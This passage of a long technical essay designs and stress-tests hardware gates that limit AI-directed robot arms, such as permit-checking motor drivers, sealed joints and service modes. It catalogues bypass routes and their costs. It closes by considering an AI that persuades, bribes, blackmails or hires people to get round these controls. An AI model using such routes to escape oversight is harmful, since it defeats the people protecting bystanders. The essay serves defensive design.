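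The Therac-25 could treat patients with a weak electron beam, or it could fire a far stronger beam at a metal target to produce X-rays. The strong beam was dangerous if the target was not in place. On the earlier Therac-20, independent circuits and mechanical interlocks prevented the strong beam from firing without the target. On the Therac-25, the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, relied on software instead.

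The software had more than one flaw. In Tyler, Texas, an operator who corrected the treatment mode within a few seconds could leave the machine with settings from both modes. In Yakima, Washington, a one-byte counter returned to zero on every 256th pass, and the program skipped a position check whenever the counter was zero. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who investigated the accidents, reported that the Therac-20's software also contained the Tyler flaw, but there it only blew fuses because hardware interlocks prevented overdoses.

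The Therac-20 and Therac-25 are close to a controlled comparison because both had the same software flaw, but only the Therac-25, which lacked hardware interlocks, harmed patients. A gate on the transistors' power supply protects a motor the way the interlocks protected the Therac-20's patients, because no error in the driver's pulse-generating code can restore power that the gate has cut off.

Research on robots supports the same separation as a defense against attackers. In *From bits to atoms*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) survey the safety of embodied AI, meaning AI that acts through a physical body. They warn that an attacker who compromises a low-level motor controller can override higher-level commands and disable the drive's own limits, which defeats the planner's collision avoidance. They recommend stopping functions that still work if the main controller is compromised, and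 add that software and wireless interfaces to those functions need protection too.

In *SoK*, Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2025) reviewed 89 studies relevant to humanoid robots and organised 39 attacks and 35 defences into seven layers. They found that conventional detection often misses attacks on firmware and sensors because those attacks occur below the software being monitored. They cite a test on an ABB IRB 140, an industrial arm, in which small changes to servo settings caused deviations that the system did not detect. Humanoids may have the same weakness, but that is an inference from an industrial arm. They also scored the security of three humanoids, Pepper, G1 EDU and Digit, at between 39.9% and 79.5%. Those scores cover the whole robot, so a buyer can't use them to judge the security of its drives.

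### What a driver can measure, and how long it has

A check in the motor driver blocks unapproved commands even if someone has changed the planner, the firmware or the command cable. Placing the check at the transistor gates also protects against changes to the driver's software.

The disadvantage of placing the check here is that less information is available. A joint's driver measures the angle, speed and current of one motor. Lifting a knife takes the same current as lifting a cup of equal weight. An unexpected rise in torque may mean that the gripper has picked up a heavier box or that it is pressing against someone's chest. A circuit at the gates of the power transistors receives even less information unless the designer adds sensors.

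Even a simple speed rule becomes clumsy when each driver has to apply it alone. If joint j turns at ω_j, and r_j is again its greatest distance from the gripper, then

gripper speed ≤ r₁|ω₁| + r₂|ω₂| + … + r₆|ω₆|.

Suppose the gripper may not exceed 0.25 metres per second and every r_j is 0.8 metres. If the six drivers cannot coordinate, the limit in each must allow for the other five joints moving at their own limits. Each joint may then turn at only 0.052 radians per second, about 3 degrees per second. A checker with data on all six joints could let one turn at 0.31 radians per second, six times as fast, when the others are still.

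The driver also has only 62.5 microseconds between corrections, and it has to control the current in that time, so it can make a few comparisons but can't check a proof of any significant length. A designer shouldn't put a slow check on the same processor either. Surve and colleagues describe an experiment in which competition for a shared processor caused delays of microseconds, which made the ROBOTIS OP3 humanoid miss deadlines in its balance routine, which ran 1,000 times a second, and fall over.

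*On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (Young, 2025) argues for accepting this narrow view. Young says no written rule can capture everything people mean by "harm", so hardware should limit a machine's speed, force and reach whatever its software does, much as a circuit breaker responds only to current. The proposal is conceptual, and he reports no tests. Such limits reduce the damage when a proof relies on a false premise. For example, if a camera misses someone, an arm limited to gentle force is less dangerous. But like other fixed rules, the limits block some safe movements, and those loose enough for useful work still allow some harmful ones.

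### The split design: one proof, many short permits

The two-gate arrangement, in which one checker approves a path and the firmware holds the arm to it, also works with the driver as the second gate. The driver enforces a few numerical limits from the proof, and it keeps producing torque only while fresh permission arrives. For a two-second lift, the process could run as follows:

1. The AI submits a path and a proof that the arm stays safe if every joint remains within stated limits.
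2. The checker tests the proof and compares its premises, such as the region where people may be, with current sensor data.
3. It sends each driver a permit containing a range of angles for each moment of the movement, a maximum speed, a maximum torque, a serial number and an expiry time. A keyed checksum protects the contents.
4. The driver verifies the checksum and rejects any serial number it has already accepted. In every cycle, it compares the measured angle and speed with the permitted values and caps the torque.
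5. The checker renews the permit every 20 milliseconds while the premises still hold. If a joint leaves its range or the permit expires, the driver brakes the motor, and safe torque off then removes power from the gates.

The driver can enforce a limit without the reasoning behind its value. It makes a few comparisons per cycle, which fit within 62.5 microseconds, and verifies the checksum in a slower routine. The angle ranges have to move with time, which requires synchronised clocks, or one joint could run ahead of the others and take the gripper off the approved path. At one radian per second, a clock error of 1 millisecond shifts a joint by 0.001 radians, which moves the gripper by up to 0.8 millimetres if r_j is 0.8 metres. The proof has to allow for that error.

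The expiry time determines how much room the arm needs. Suppose that the gripper moves at speed u towards a person who approaches at speed v, the driver can brake at a rate α, and a permit lasts T seconds. After the last renewal, the gap between them can shrink by up to

(u + v)T + u²/(2α) + vu/α.

The first term covers the life of the permit, and the other two cover the gripper's and the person's movement during braking. With u = 1, v = 1.6 and α = 5, a 50-millisecond permit gives 0.55 metres and a half-second permit gives 1.72 metres. The time the cameras take to detect the person adds to both figures. If permits are very short, lost messages stop the arm. With a 50-millisecond permit renewed every 20 milliseconds, the arm keeps moving after one lost message but stops after two in a row.

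This arrangement greatly reduces what the designer has to trust. A hostile planner or compromised firmware can still send bad commands, but the driver executes them only within the permitted limits. Altering a permit as it travels over the cable invalidates the permit's checksum. The designer still has to protect the checker, its sensors, the secret key and the driver. The driver's share of the work is small enough for engineers to verify.

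Some of the parts already exist. IEC 61800-5-2 also defines functions that limit speed, position and torque, and many certified drives offer them, although integrators usually set the limits when they install the machine rather than for each movement. Robotics 24/7's *Wilder X unveils a proposed machine-side governance boundary for physical AI* reports a plan for an external device that would withhold a motion-enable signal when the required evidence is absent, stale or contradictory. Wilder X has filed two provisional patent applications, but its records do not show a completed prototype. The forum post *Should robot software have execution authorization separate from deployment?* presents its author's open-source project, RLSOK, which issues short-lived execution permits for robot software. RLSOK leaves emergency stops and safety controllers to other equipment, so it corresponds to the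 upper half of the split design.

### Sentinel: a limiter between controller and actuator

Keith Gariepy's fundraising proposal *Sentinel* describes a bench prototype of the same name that resembles the lower half. He built it around a small microcontroller board that sits on the command path between an untrusted controller and an actuator. The device compares each command with stored limits and passes on an acceptable version. In the demonstration, the actuator moves freely between 10 and 170 degrees, and the device replaces any request outside that range with the nearest limit. It logs both the requested and the applied value. The specification also covers caps on speed and acceleration.

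Gariepy chose to correct excessive commands instead of blocking them, because frequent stops would give users a reason to remove the device. That concern is sensible for any proof gate, but a gate can't simply adopt his solution, because a proof about one movement may not cover an altered version of it. His default stop holds the joint in place with limited effort, which avoids assuming that an unpowered arm is always safe.

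Sentinel does not check proofs, and Gariepy says it is not a safety-rated device. It filters commands on their way to the actuator, upstream of where safe torque off acts, so anyone who connects another controller downstream of it avoids the limits. He has postponed tests of tampering and bypass, as well as the addition of a separate position sensor to confirm how the joint moved.

Little evidence has been published. Gariepy plans to release success rates, delays and the results of tests with malformed commands, but the proposal gives no figures for these. *Proposal*, a post on the Open Robotics forum, announces a draft specification and a sample "evidence pack", a bundle of settings, logs and timing data, and invites criticism of the format. The sample shows how results would be presented, but it is not an independent test of the device.

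According to one reply to the post, a useful test would send commands by a route that the device does not supervise, because most real failures involve a second route rather than a weak check on the first. The test would also record what happens when the supervising process stops, and whether a limit that works at 10 commands a second still works at 200. A buyer could ask for the same test of any product that claims to control an actuator.

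### The motor's own leads

An adversary can bypass even the deepest electronic check by connecting another compatible drive to the motor's leads, which can then turn the motor without a permit or a proof. This takes physical access, a spare drive and the skills of a professional drive installer. Making all six joints of an arm work together takes far more effort than moving one, because the adversary has to replace and coordinate six drives. A motor with an unusual position sensor adds further work.

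Pairing is often the first defence designers consider. It links two parts cryptographically so that one won't work with an unrecognised replacement for the other. If the driver shares a key with the checker, it can reject commands from an unknown controller, which closes the gap left by a check in firmware. NVIDIA's Halos robotics system offers something similar for links to sensors and actuators, using MACsec, a standard for authenticating and encrypting Ethernet traffic.

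But pairing protects a connection only if the receiving part can verify the sender. A driver paired with a motor can reject a different motor, but a different driver can still run the original motor because copper windings cannot verify a key. To prevent this, the designer has to put the driver where nobody can easily reach its connection to the windings.

Potting fills the driver's housing with resin. An intruder has to remove the resin without destroying the parts underneath, which takes patience and tools that an ordinary repair doesn't need. The resin must also cover the motor's terminals, because an intruder could otherwise bypass the driver and power the motor directly through the exposed leads.

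Resin also affects cooling. If P watts flow through a layer of thickness L and area A, the temperature difference across it is

ΔT = PL/(kA),

where k is the resin's thermal conductivity. Take 10 watts flowing through 5 millimetres of resin over an area of 20 square centimetres. An ordinary epoxy, with k about 0.2 watts per metre per degree, gives a difference of 125 degrees, far too much for most electronics. A resin filled with heat-conducting particles, with k about 2, gives 12.5 degrees. It costs more and weighs more, but it may cool the board better than still air would.

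The most thorough option is to build the driver and the permit check into the motor's housing, so that only a power cable and a data cable come out. An adversary then has to open the motor and reach the windings, or replace the whole unit. Some robot joints already combine a motor and a drive in one housing.

Electronics next to hot windings limit the motor's power. Heating in the windings rises with the square of the current, while torque rises in proportion to the current. If the windings alone could run 90 degrees above room temperature but the electronics limit the unit to 50, continuous torque falls to √(50/90), or about 75%, of what the windings would allow. The designer can accept a weaker joint, fit a larger motor or add cooling.

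| Measure | What gets harder | Heat | Price | Servicing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairing the checker and driver | Using another controller or sending forged permits | Almost no effect | A security chip and a system for managing keys | Each replacement part needs authorised pairing |
| Potting the driver and motor terminals | Reaching the circuit or the leads | Depends on the resin and the path to the heat sink | Cheap material, but slower assembly and more scrap | A faulty board usually means a new unit |
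| Building the driver into the motor | Powering the original windings from another drive | Less continuous torque, or extra cooling | A redesigned joint | Motor and electronics are replaced together |

The measures work best together. Without pairing, a driver sealed inside the motor would still accept commands from any controller on its data cable. An enclosure that detects intrusion could also erase the key when someone opens the joint. Right-to-repair laws may restrict how a manufacturer controls the pairing of spare parts, and none of these measures stops an owner from buying a different arm.

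### Permissive action links

Nuclear weapons designers have worked for decades on checks that must withstand people who hold the device. A permissive action link is a lock that prevents anyone from arming a weapon without the right code. These links began to replace mechanical combination locks in the early 1960s. An early electromechanical version for the Pershing missile's warhead used a single four-digit code. Nuclear Weapon Archive describes systems that require two codes, entered at the same time or close together, so that no one person can arm the weapon.

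Designers built the later locks deep inside the weapon so that an intruder could not simply wire around them. One designer compared bypassing such a lock to removing someone's tonsils from the wrong end. Concern about insiders also led the United States to add use controls to its bombers and strategic missiles by about 1977. Submarines relied for much longer on procedures that involved several keys and most of the crew, a barrier that is missing when the owner of a robot arm works alone.

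Two ideas from weapon safety apply to motors. Designers wanted the signal that readies a weapon to have a pattern that an accident was very unlikely to produce, because a stray voltage might otherwise ready the weapon. A permit with a keyed checksum is likewise harder to produce by accident than a 24-volt signal, and it also resists forgery. Weapons also contain "weak links", parts that fail early in a fire or crash and leave the weapon unable to detonate. A robot joint could similarly include a part that breaks when someone separates the driver from the windings, but the manufacturer would have to accept that a clumsy, honest repair could destroy the joint.

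The comparison is limited because a nuclear weapon works only if many specialised parts act in the right order, and someone who removes the lock still needs those parts to function. A motor needs only current, which any compatible drive can supply. Placing a lock deep inside a robot joint therefore makes it harder to bypass only if the parts around it are also hard to replace, for example because the motor, gearbox, position sensor and driver form one sealed unit whose components nobody sells separately.

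## Testing a design against its owner and technicians

An owner or technician will take the easiest way around the check, however deep the designer puts it. That may be a wire, a menu in the service software or a different robot. A reviewer has to find that route first and compare the effort and money it takes with what the person would gain.

### Five questions about each route

The review starts from a drawing of the whole actuation chain, including cables, connectors, sensors, update channels and service functions. At every part, the reviewer asks whether someone could rewire it, replace it, reconfigure it or deceive it. Each "yes" is a route, and the reviewer then asks five questions:

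1. What skill does the person need?
2. What tools and parts does the job take, and what do they cost?
3. How long does it take the first time, and how long for someone who has a copy of the method?
4. What does the person gain?
5. What trace would a later inspection find, and can the person remove it?

Skill, tools and time add up to a cost C. If the person gains G and faces a penalty F with probability p, bypassing pays when

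G > C + pF.

The trace matters because it raises p. The cost of repeating a bypass needs its own entry because it can be far lower than the cost of the first.

A design is only as strong as its easiest bypass route. If three routes take 40 hours, six hours, and ten minutes, the design resists for ten minutes, and spending money to extend the longest route to 80 hours would not increase that time.

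### Four positions, two people

The table applies these questions to a six-jointed arm. The owner has no help from the manufacturer, while the technician has the manufacturer's service software and spare parts. The times and prices are rough engineering estimates, and a buyer should replace them with results from a timed trial on the actual product.

| Position of the check | Easiest route | Owner | Technician | Trace |
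|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning software | Commanding the arm from a computer without the checker | A programmer's skills and a laptop; hours to days | Minutes, if the service software can move the arm | A gap in the planner's log |
| Controller firmware | Replacing the controller or using its service mode | Robotics experience and a spare controller; days, or weeks if the protocol is secret | About an hour | A new serial number, if anything records it |
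| Motor driver that requires permits | Powering the motors from ordinary drives | A drive installer's skills and several thousand euros; weeks | Days, or minutes if a service function turns the permit check off | Opened housings and foreign parts, or only a log entry |
| Power electronics, enabled by a plain 24-volt line | Supplying the voltage from another source | An electrician's skills; under an hour if the wiring is within reach | Minutes | Altered wiring, which is easy to restore |

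The last row shows that depth alone doesn't protect a check, because the gate that is hardest to bypass with software may be the easiest to bypass by hand. If the gate requires a signed permit and sits inside a sealed joint, the easiest route becomes the one in the row above, which then also requires opening the joint.

In every row the technician needs less time than the owner, mostly because the manufacturer has supplied the means of bypass. A reviewer should so ask which service functions can move a joint without a proof before asking how thick the resin is. An owner wants a machine that is more useful for years, whereas a technician usually wants to finish today's job and may leave the check off because nobody asked for it to be turned back on.

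At any of the four positions, the owner can give the checker false premises without opening anything, because the owner usually installs the cameras and enters the workspace boundaries. This takes little skill, and the only trace may be a settings file that doesn't match the real room.

### How often people defeat machine safeguards

The best evidence on motive comes from factories, where people have worked beside inconvenient safeguards for decades. DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports a survey by the German accident insurers' research institute. Between 2020 and 2022, 839 people responded, nearly 70% of them safety professionals. On average, respondents estimated that people had defeated safeguards on 27.2% of the machines in the companies they knew, with 17.2% defeated temporarily for particular tasks and 10% permanently.

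The type of safeguard made a large difference:

| Safeguard | Respondents who said people defeat it frequently or permanently |
|---|---|
| Movable guards, such as a door with a switch that stops the machine | 45.4% |
| Fixed guards, such as fences | 32.1% |
| Protective devices, such as light barriers and two-hand controls | 14.9% |

According to DGUV, people generally find protective devices such as light barriers less of a hindrance than guards such as doors. A proof gate that passes safe movements without delay would resemble a light barrier, which a worker notices only when stepping through it. A gate that keeps halting the arm for reasons nobody can see would be more like a door.

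When asked which tasks most often prompt people to defeat a safeguard, 63.3% of respondents named troubleshooting and clearing faults, 52.1% setup and adjustment, and 51.1% repair. All of these tasks require someone to watch the machine up close while it moves.

Just over half of the respondents (50.7%) said that a superior had known of a defeated safeguard in their company, and only 16.9% could rule it out. Of all respondents, 21.3% had seen a manufacturer's own staff defeat safeguards during installation or servicing. A few reported that fitters had explained how to defeat them, or that a machine had arrived with the means to do so. These percentages are shares of respondents, and one incident in a large factory is enough for a "yes", so they don't measure how often safeguards are defeated. They are still evidence against any design that trusts the manufacturer's technicians by default.

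Respondents whose superiors tolerated defeating safeguards estimated that 33% of machines were defeated, compared with 22.9% among other respondents. They were also about twice as likely to report an accident caused by the practice (36.8% against 17.9%). Tolerant managers may cause some of this, but badly designed machines could lead to both the tolerance and the accidents. Respondents from firms with fewer than 50 employees gave a higher average estimate of defeated machines than those from large companies, 37.1% against 23.1%. A small workshop with a proof-gated arm would have no safety department and few people to notice a bypass.

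All of these figures come from respondents' opinions, not from a count of machines. The insurers recruited respondents through trade fairs, journals and social media, so people already worried about the problem may have been more likely to reply. The answers also varied widely.

An earlier German study gave a higher figure, but the two surveys differ too much to establish whether tampering has declined. HVBG, the accident insurers' federation at the time, consulted around 1,000 experts and reported in 2006 that tampering affected at least 37% of stationary industrial machines. The new survey's estimate was 27.2%, and 57.3% of its respondents believed that the practice had declined over ten years. However, DGUV describes the 2006 study as one of metalworking machines, and the new survey's estimate for wood and metal companies was 39.6%, which shows no improvement.

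Evidence from other countries is thinner but consistent. *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* (2020) cites a survey of 300 Swiss companies, half of which had defeated protective devices. HSE's *Identifying the human factors associated with the defeating of interlocks*, a small British study, found that managers and operators of computer-controlled machine tools regarded the practice as normal. A designer should expect a substantial minority of owners to bypass a safeguard that gets in their way, even when it protects them or their staff. A proof gate may protect strangers instead, which gives the owner less reason to keep it.

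### Rating the incentive to defeat

ISO 14119, the international standard for devices that stop a machine when someone opens a guard, gives machine designers a standard method for finding such incentives before a product ships. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the final draft of the current edition, defines defeat as a reasonably foreseeable action, by hand or with readily available objects, that disables or bypasses such a device. This definition covers tape, coins and common hand tools, but not an engineer who spends three weeks fitting new drives, so compliance with ISO 14119 doesn't show that a design can withstand a determined owner.

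The German insurers' institute developed the rating method and offers it as a free web application, which IFA's *MaSeM* describes. A reviewer would use it as follows:

1. List the machine's operating modes and every task that people do in the protected area, including cleaning, setup and fault clearance.
2. For each task, ask whether the operating mode permits it and whether anyone can do it without defeating the safeguard.
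3. Rate what a person would gain by defeating the safeguard. Pilz's *Stop manipulation* (2020) reproduces the table, with eleven possible gains such as faster work, a better view and fewer interruptions, each scored as none, minor or substantial.
4. Redesign the machine or add an operating mode to remove the gains, then rate it again.
5. Make the safeguard harder to defeat if some incentive remains.

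IFA's *A new app* (2018) counts even a minor gain as an incentive. If the answer to either question in step 2 is no, the machine is unsafe regardless of the other scores, because somebody has to defeat the safeguard to do the job.

A robot arm with a proof gate can fail this test even if its proofs are flawless:

| Task | Possible with the gate on? | Gain from defeating it |
|---|---|---|
| Routine lifting | Yes | None, or substantial if the gate often rejects safe movements |
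| Teaching a new path while standing beside the arm | No, if every proof assumes that nobody is within reach | The task becomes possible |
| Clearing a jam | No, if the jam has put the arm in a position that the contract forbids | Production restarts sooner |
| Testing a repaired joint | No, if the checker needs data from all six joints and one is disconnected | The technician can finish the repair |

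Three of these four tasks would lead honest people to bypass the check. To prevent this, the designer has to write a separate contract for each one before the arm goes on sale.

A trial in Quebec gives some reason to worry about the second row. Five safety practitioners applied a tool based on the ISO method to 18 machines and 37 activities in four plants, choosing from 72 possible incentives to bypass safeguards. *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* reports that teaching a robot inside its cell received the highest rating for probability of bypassing. The practitioners relied on judgement for these ratings and did not track whether people actually bypassed the safeguards, so the trial shows that the method is usable but not that its predictions are right.

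### Why false rejections matter so much

A false rejection occurs when the gate blocks a movement that would have been safe. The AI may have failed to find a proof in time, a camera may have flickered, or the safety margin may be larger than the situation needs. The Quebec tool covers this under unreliable safeguards, whose false alarms and trips tempt people to bypass them. The practitioners did not select that entry for any of their activities, although the paper's review of earlier research lists poor reliability among the most frequent reasons for bypassing. A proof gate has many more chances to be wrong than a guard or light curtain, because it checks whether every movement is safe and they seldom have to.

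The cost is easy to estimate. Suppose that an arm makes N movements per shift, the gate wrongly rejects a fraction f of them, and each rejection costs c minutes. The owner loses N·f·c minutes per shift, so a bypass that takes B minutes of work pays for itself after

B/(N·f·c) shifts.

For 2,000 movements, five minutes per stop and a bypass that takes four hours:

| False rejections | Time lost per shift | Shifts until the bypass pays |
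|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 minutes | 2.4 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 minutes | 24 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 minute | 240 |

If a designer cuts false rejections tenfold, a bypass takes ten times as long to save the owner the time spent on it. Making the bypass ten times as laborious has the same effect, but fewer false rejections also give the owner a better machine. A buyer should therefore ask for both the bypass time and the false rejection rate on work like their own. The designer can also reduce the time lost to each rejection. An arm that retries the movement more slowly, using a proof that needs a smaller margin, might lose two seconds instead of the five minutes lost to a full stop.

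### Diesel trucks: a limit that owners pay to remove

Emission controls on diesel vehicles are a harder test than factory safeguards, because they mostly benefit people other than those who work with them. Many diesel engines inject a liquid called diesel exhaust fluid into the exhaust so that a catalyst can remove nitrogen oxides. Software in the engine controller monitors the system and reduces the engine's power or the vehicle's speed if the fluid runs out or a component fails. The trade calls this a derate. It resembles a check in controller firmware, since code on the owner's machine limits what the machine can do.

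The usual bypass is reconfiguration. Companies sell software that lets a diesel engine run with its emissions filters and catalysts removed, and that suppresses the fault codes and the warning light. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Tampered Diesel Pickup Trucks* (2020) estimated that owners had removed the emissions controls from more than 550,000 heavy pickups in about a decade, roughly 15% of the diesel trucks originally certified with them.

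EPA's investigators used sales records from 26 companies and counted each sale as one truck, because sellers generally lock the software to a single vehicle. The agency cautioned that the count wasn't an estimate of national prevalence. It omits sellers that EPA never investigated and trucks whose owners changed the software but kept the hardware. It could also be too high, because some buyers may not have installed what they bought. In a later podcast, EPA (2023) suggested that the rate could be as high as 40% of all diesel trucks, but acknowledged that no one really knows.

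The bypass also scaled without anyone visiting the trucks. *Enforcement rollback, Trump pardons for diesel ‘defeat devices’ raise pollution concern* (Reichley, 2026) describes a business that disabled the monitoring software remotely for up to $4,500 a truck and took in $4.3 million over two years. At that price, it must have disabled the software on at least 950 trucks. A review that considers only technicians working on the truck in person would miss this.

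Owners who pay such prices for a bypass must want more than savings on fluid. NRDC's *Comments on Proposed Rule, Amendments and Nonconformance Penalties for Model Year 2027* (2026) gives a price of $3.50 for a gallon of fluid, which treats about 50 gallons of diesel. A truck that burns 10,000 gallons a year therefore needs about $700 of fluid, and a $4,500 bypass would take more than six years to pay off. EPA says owners also want to avoid the cost and time of maintaining the controls, and some want more power or better fuel economy. A breakdown that strands a working truck costs far more than the fluid, just as a factory loses more money from a five-minute stop than from the failed proof itself.

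Penalties did little to change the calculation for individual owners. In 2020 the maximum civil penalty for an individual was $4,819 per act of tampering, a tenth of the maximum for a manufacturer or dealer, and federal enforcement concentrated on sellers. If one tampering owner in a hundred had paid the maximum, the expected penalty, pF in the earlier formula, would have been $48. EPA resolved more than 70 civil cases over a few years, involving over a million devices, which shows that action against sellers can work at scale and that the market was large.

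Enforcement weakened in 2026. The Justice Department ended criminal prosecutions in January, though civil penalties remain possible, according to *DOJ ends criminal prosecutions of vehicle emissions ‘defeat devices’* (Guillén, 2026). In July President Trump pardoned nine people convicted of such offences, including the owner of the remote service. That month EPA also proposed to abolish the derates, which *EPA finally unveils relaxed NOx rule* (Wolfe, 2026) called troublesome. The rule was still not final in mid-November, according to *What fleets need to know about EPA’s proposed 2027 NOx rule changes* (Clark, 2026).

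The environmental group NRDC and seven other organisations object that the derate is the main reason owners comply, and that tampering will spread without it. They calculate that if only 2% of heavy vehicles ran without fluid, total nitrogen oxide emissions from such vehicles over the coming decades would rise by 21% to 38%. The 2% is an assumption rather than a forecast. Still, a proof gate that regularly stranded its owners could also be removed by law, before tamperers removed it.

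### Drones and e-bikes

Geofencing keeps a drone out of restricted airspace by comparing its satellite position with a stored map. DJI, the largest maker of consumer drones, built mandatory no-fly zones into its products, and even pilots with permission to enter a zone needed the company to unlock it. Some owners modified their drones instead. In January 2025, DJI replaced the zones in the United States with warnings that the pilot can dismiss, a year after a similar change in much of Europe. The company argued that responsibility belongs with the operator, and that pilots with permission had lost time waiting for it to unlock zones. False rejections caused these delays, because the map included the zones but not the pilots' permissions. A proof checker that takes its boundaries from a fixed map would reject permitted actions for the same reason.

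In the European Union, the motor of an ordinary e-bike must stop assisting at 25 kilometres per hour. Tuning kits commonly get round this by feeding the motor's controller a false speed, which leaves the limiter intact. Bosch, a large supplier of e-bike motors, responded by adding software that cuts assistance when it detects implausible speed readings. A proof gate would need to check its own premises in the same way, by comparing several measurements. Dutch police instead test suspicious bikes on roadside roller benches. A roller measures what the bike does, so it catches any kind of tampering, including kinds the manufacturer never thought of. The equivalent test for a robot arm would command an unsafe movement without a proof and check whether the arm stays still.

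Limits on both products depended on their owners' continued cooperation, and owners gained little from cooperating. Dutch roadside checks work because e-bikes use public roads, but they would not reach a robot arm in a private workshop.

### Service modes: how repair keeps a door open

A technician repairing a machine needs to move a joint to test it. DGUV's *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen* (2021), guidance from the German insurers, lists a lack of suitable operating modes for manual work as a frequent cause of defeated safeguards. It adds that people who defeat a safeguard for a rare task may not restore it, so the defeat can become permanent. A service mode gives the technician an approved way to do the job, but it also offers a ready-made way to reconfigure the machine.

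The same dispute arose over American farm machinery in 2026. Tractors have derates too, and farmers complained that a fault during harvest could leave them waiting for a dealer. In February EPA issued guidance that owners may temporarily disable emission controls to make repairs, as its *Freedom to Fix Guidance* explains. A trade association of equipment distributors, quoted by Farm Equipment (2026), thought on first reading that this changed neither law nor practice. But the guidance led John Deere to offer a software tool, available from March, that lets customers and independent repairers temporarily override the derate, according to the company's *Why EPA Guidance Matters for Farmers and Equipment Owners*.

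Farmers and repairers have a strong case for temporary overrides, since a day's delay can ruin part of a crop and a dealer with exclusive tools has little reason to hurry or to charge less. The argument against overrides is that software can't distinguish a repair from a pretext, and someone could keep renewing an override. How much this matters depends on the harm. A robot arm that runs without a proof for a minute can injure someone, while a week of extra exhaust from one tractor adds only a little to total pollution.

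For the arm, the designer can reduce the conflict by keeping the checks on in service mode and permitting only limited motion. The drivers could let one joint turn at a time, at no more than 0.31 radians per second, which keeps the gripper below 0.25 metres per second on the arm described earlier. They would supply torque only while the technician holds down a switch, and the permission would lapse after, say, 30 minutes. Full-speed tests would need an empty, closed cell. Most repairs are possible within these limits, but the mode would be impractical for production because the robot would move very slowly and need a person beside it to hold the switch.

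The technician can also help find bypasses. DGUV advises service staff who find a defeated safeguard to restore it where possible, record it in the service report and inform both the operator and the manufacturer. It also cites a German case in which someone had dismantled a light barrier on a glass-grinding machine and an apprentice died. A court gave the company's management a prison sentence and a fine for tolerating the bypass. A technician who reports a bypass may lose a customer, though, so a manufacturer that relies on such reports should itself pay for the visit.

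### Who may authorise a spare part?

Pairing, which makes one part reject an unrecognised replacement for another, conflicts more sharply with the law. In 2024 Oregon became the first American state to restrict it. Oregon's law bars manufacturers from using pairing to stop independent repairers from installing working parts, or to degrade a device that contains them. Colorado and Washington have since restricted pairing too. The Oregon and Washington laws mainly cover consumer electronics, so they probably don't apply to an industrial arm, but they may apply to a household robot.

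The European Union's directive on the repair of goods has applied since 31 July 2026. For listed consumer products, manufacturers may not use contracts, hardware or software to impede repair unless legitimate and objective factors justify it, and they may not prevent independent repairers from using compatible or second-hand parts that meet legal requirements. The list includes washing machines, phones and products with e-bike batteries, but not robot arms. If household robots were added, a manufacturer would have to show that its pairing serves safety rather than its sales of spare parts.

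Supporters of these laws argue that pairing lets a manufacturer set the price of every repair, turns working second-hand parts into waste and makes a device unrepairable once the company closes. Apple opposed the Oregon bill, arguing that it would force devices to accept parts of unknown origin, including fingerprint sensors that guard the owner's data. The manufacturer's argument is even stronger for a proof gate, because a replacement driver that ignores permits removes the check from that joint. But it justifies pairing only the parts that enforce the check, not a gearbox, a fan or a length of cable.

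Separating approval from sale would answer much of the objection. An independent body could certify any driver that enforces permits, whoever makes it, and the checker would accept every driver with a valid certificate. A used driver would keep its certificate, and a repair shop could install it without asking the original manufacturer. This would require trusting more parties, since one careless certifier or one stolen signing key would let in drivers that don't enforce permits. The body would also need funding and would have to outlive the manufacturers. Still, a buyer who expects to run an arm for fifteen years may face a larger risk from depending on a single company's key server.

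### The owner who buys another arm

An owner can avoid the gate and its protections by replacing the device. Suppose a comparable arm without a gate costs 8,000 euros and the gated one would sell second-hand for 5,000. Switching then costs the owner 3,000 euros plus the time to install the new arm. Once every way of bypassing the gate costs more than that, further protection has no effect on this owner. The same limit applies to replacing parts, because someone with enough skill can keep the frame and gearboxes and replace everything electrical.

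The gate remains useful where someone else decides which machine is used. An employer, a landlord, an insurer or a laboratory that rents out robot time can require a gated arm and check that it is still there. The gate also helps where ungated devices are scarce, though no feature of the gated device can control their supply.

People who want to control AI chips face the same difficulty. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses chips with a built-in processor that can enforce or verify rules about how people use them. Even if every new AI chip had this processor, many recent chips would still lack it, and a government or company could assemble those into a powerful cluster. Aarne and Petrie propose a census of existing chips from manufacturers' sales records, followed by a registry and random inspections. They hope manufacturers could recall and retrofit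 some of the chips, and they think consumer graphics cards could probably stay exempt.

They expect high coverage because a few multinational companies own most of these chips and keep them in a limited number of large data centres. Some chips would escape the scheme, and a secret government data centre would be hard to rule out. Gaps of that size would not defeat the scheme's main purpose, because training a leading model takes a great many chips. However, a few uncontrolled chips may be enough to run or modify an existing model.

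Robot arms lack most of these advantages. Many companies make motors and drives, which also go into pumps, lifts and machine tools, and sales records don't show which ones will end up in robots. Missing even one arm also matters, because a single ungated arm can hurt the person next to it, whereas a few missing chips aren't enough to train a frontier model. A registry is more plausible for specialised machines with few makers and identifiable customers, such as DNA synthesisers. A regulator could require the gate on new synthesisers and offer owners of old ones a retrofit or a trade-in, though machines sold before the rule took effect might still be resold without a record.

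## Testing a design against an AI that directs people

An AI without a body has to reach the hardware through people, and Tegmark and Omohundro expect that it could persuade, bribe or blackmail them. They add that a small group with the power to cause a catastrophe becomes a target, so they propose using provable contracts to control when a dangerous action may go ahead. But people still install and repair the hardware that enforces those contracts, so a reviewer has to ask what an AI could get these people to do.

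This adversary changes the earlier rule that bypassing is worthwhile when G > C + pF. A hostile AI may gain far more from a single unchecked movement than an owner gains in production time. The helper bears the penalty F but won't take it into account without knowing what the job is for. The cost C is also lower if the AI supplies the skill.

### Hiring people for physical tasks

RentAHuman, a marketplace that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents advertise tasks, book workers and pay them through escrow. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected the 303 tasks publicly visible on 20 February. Of these, 99 (32.7%) were posted through software channels, which people can also use, so some may not have come from AI agents. The median price across all tasks was $25 per worker. One task, posted by an agent account, was to deliver an item to a particular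 person in Barcelona at an exact time.

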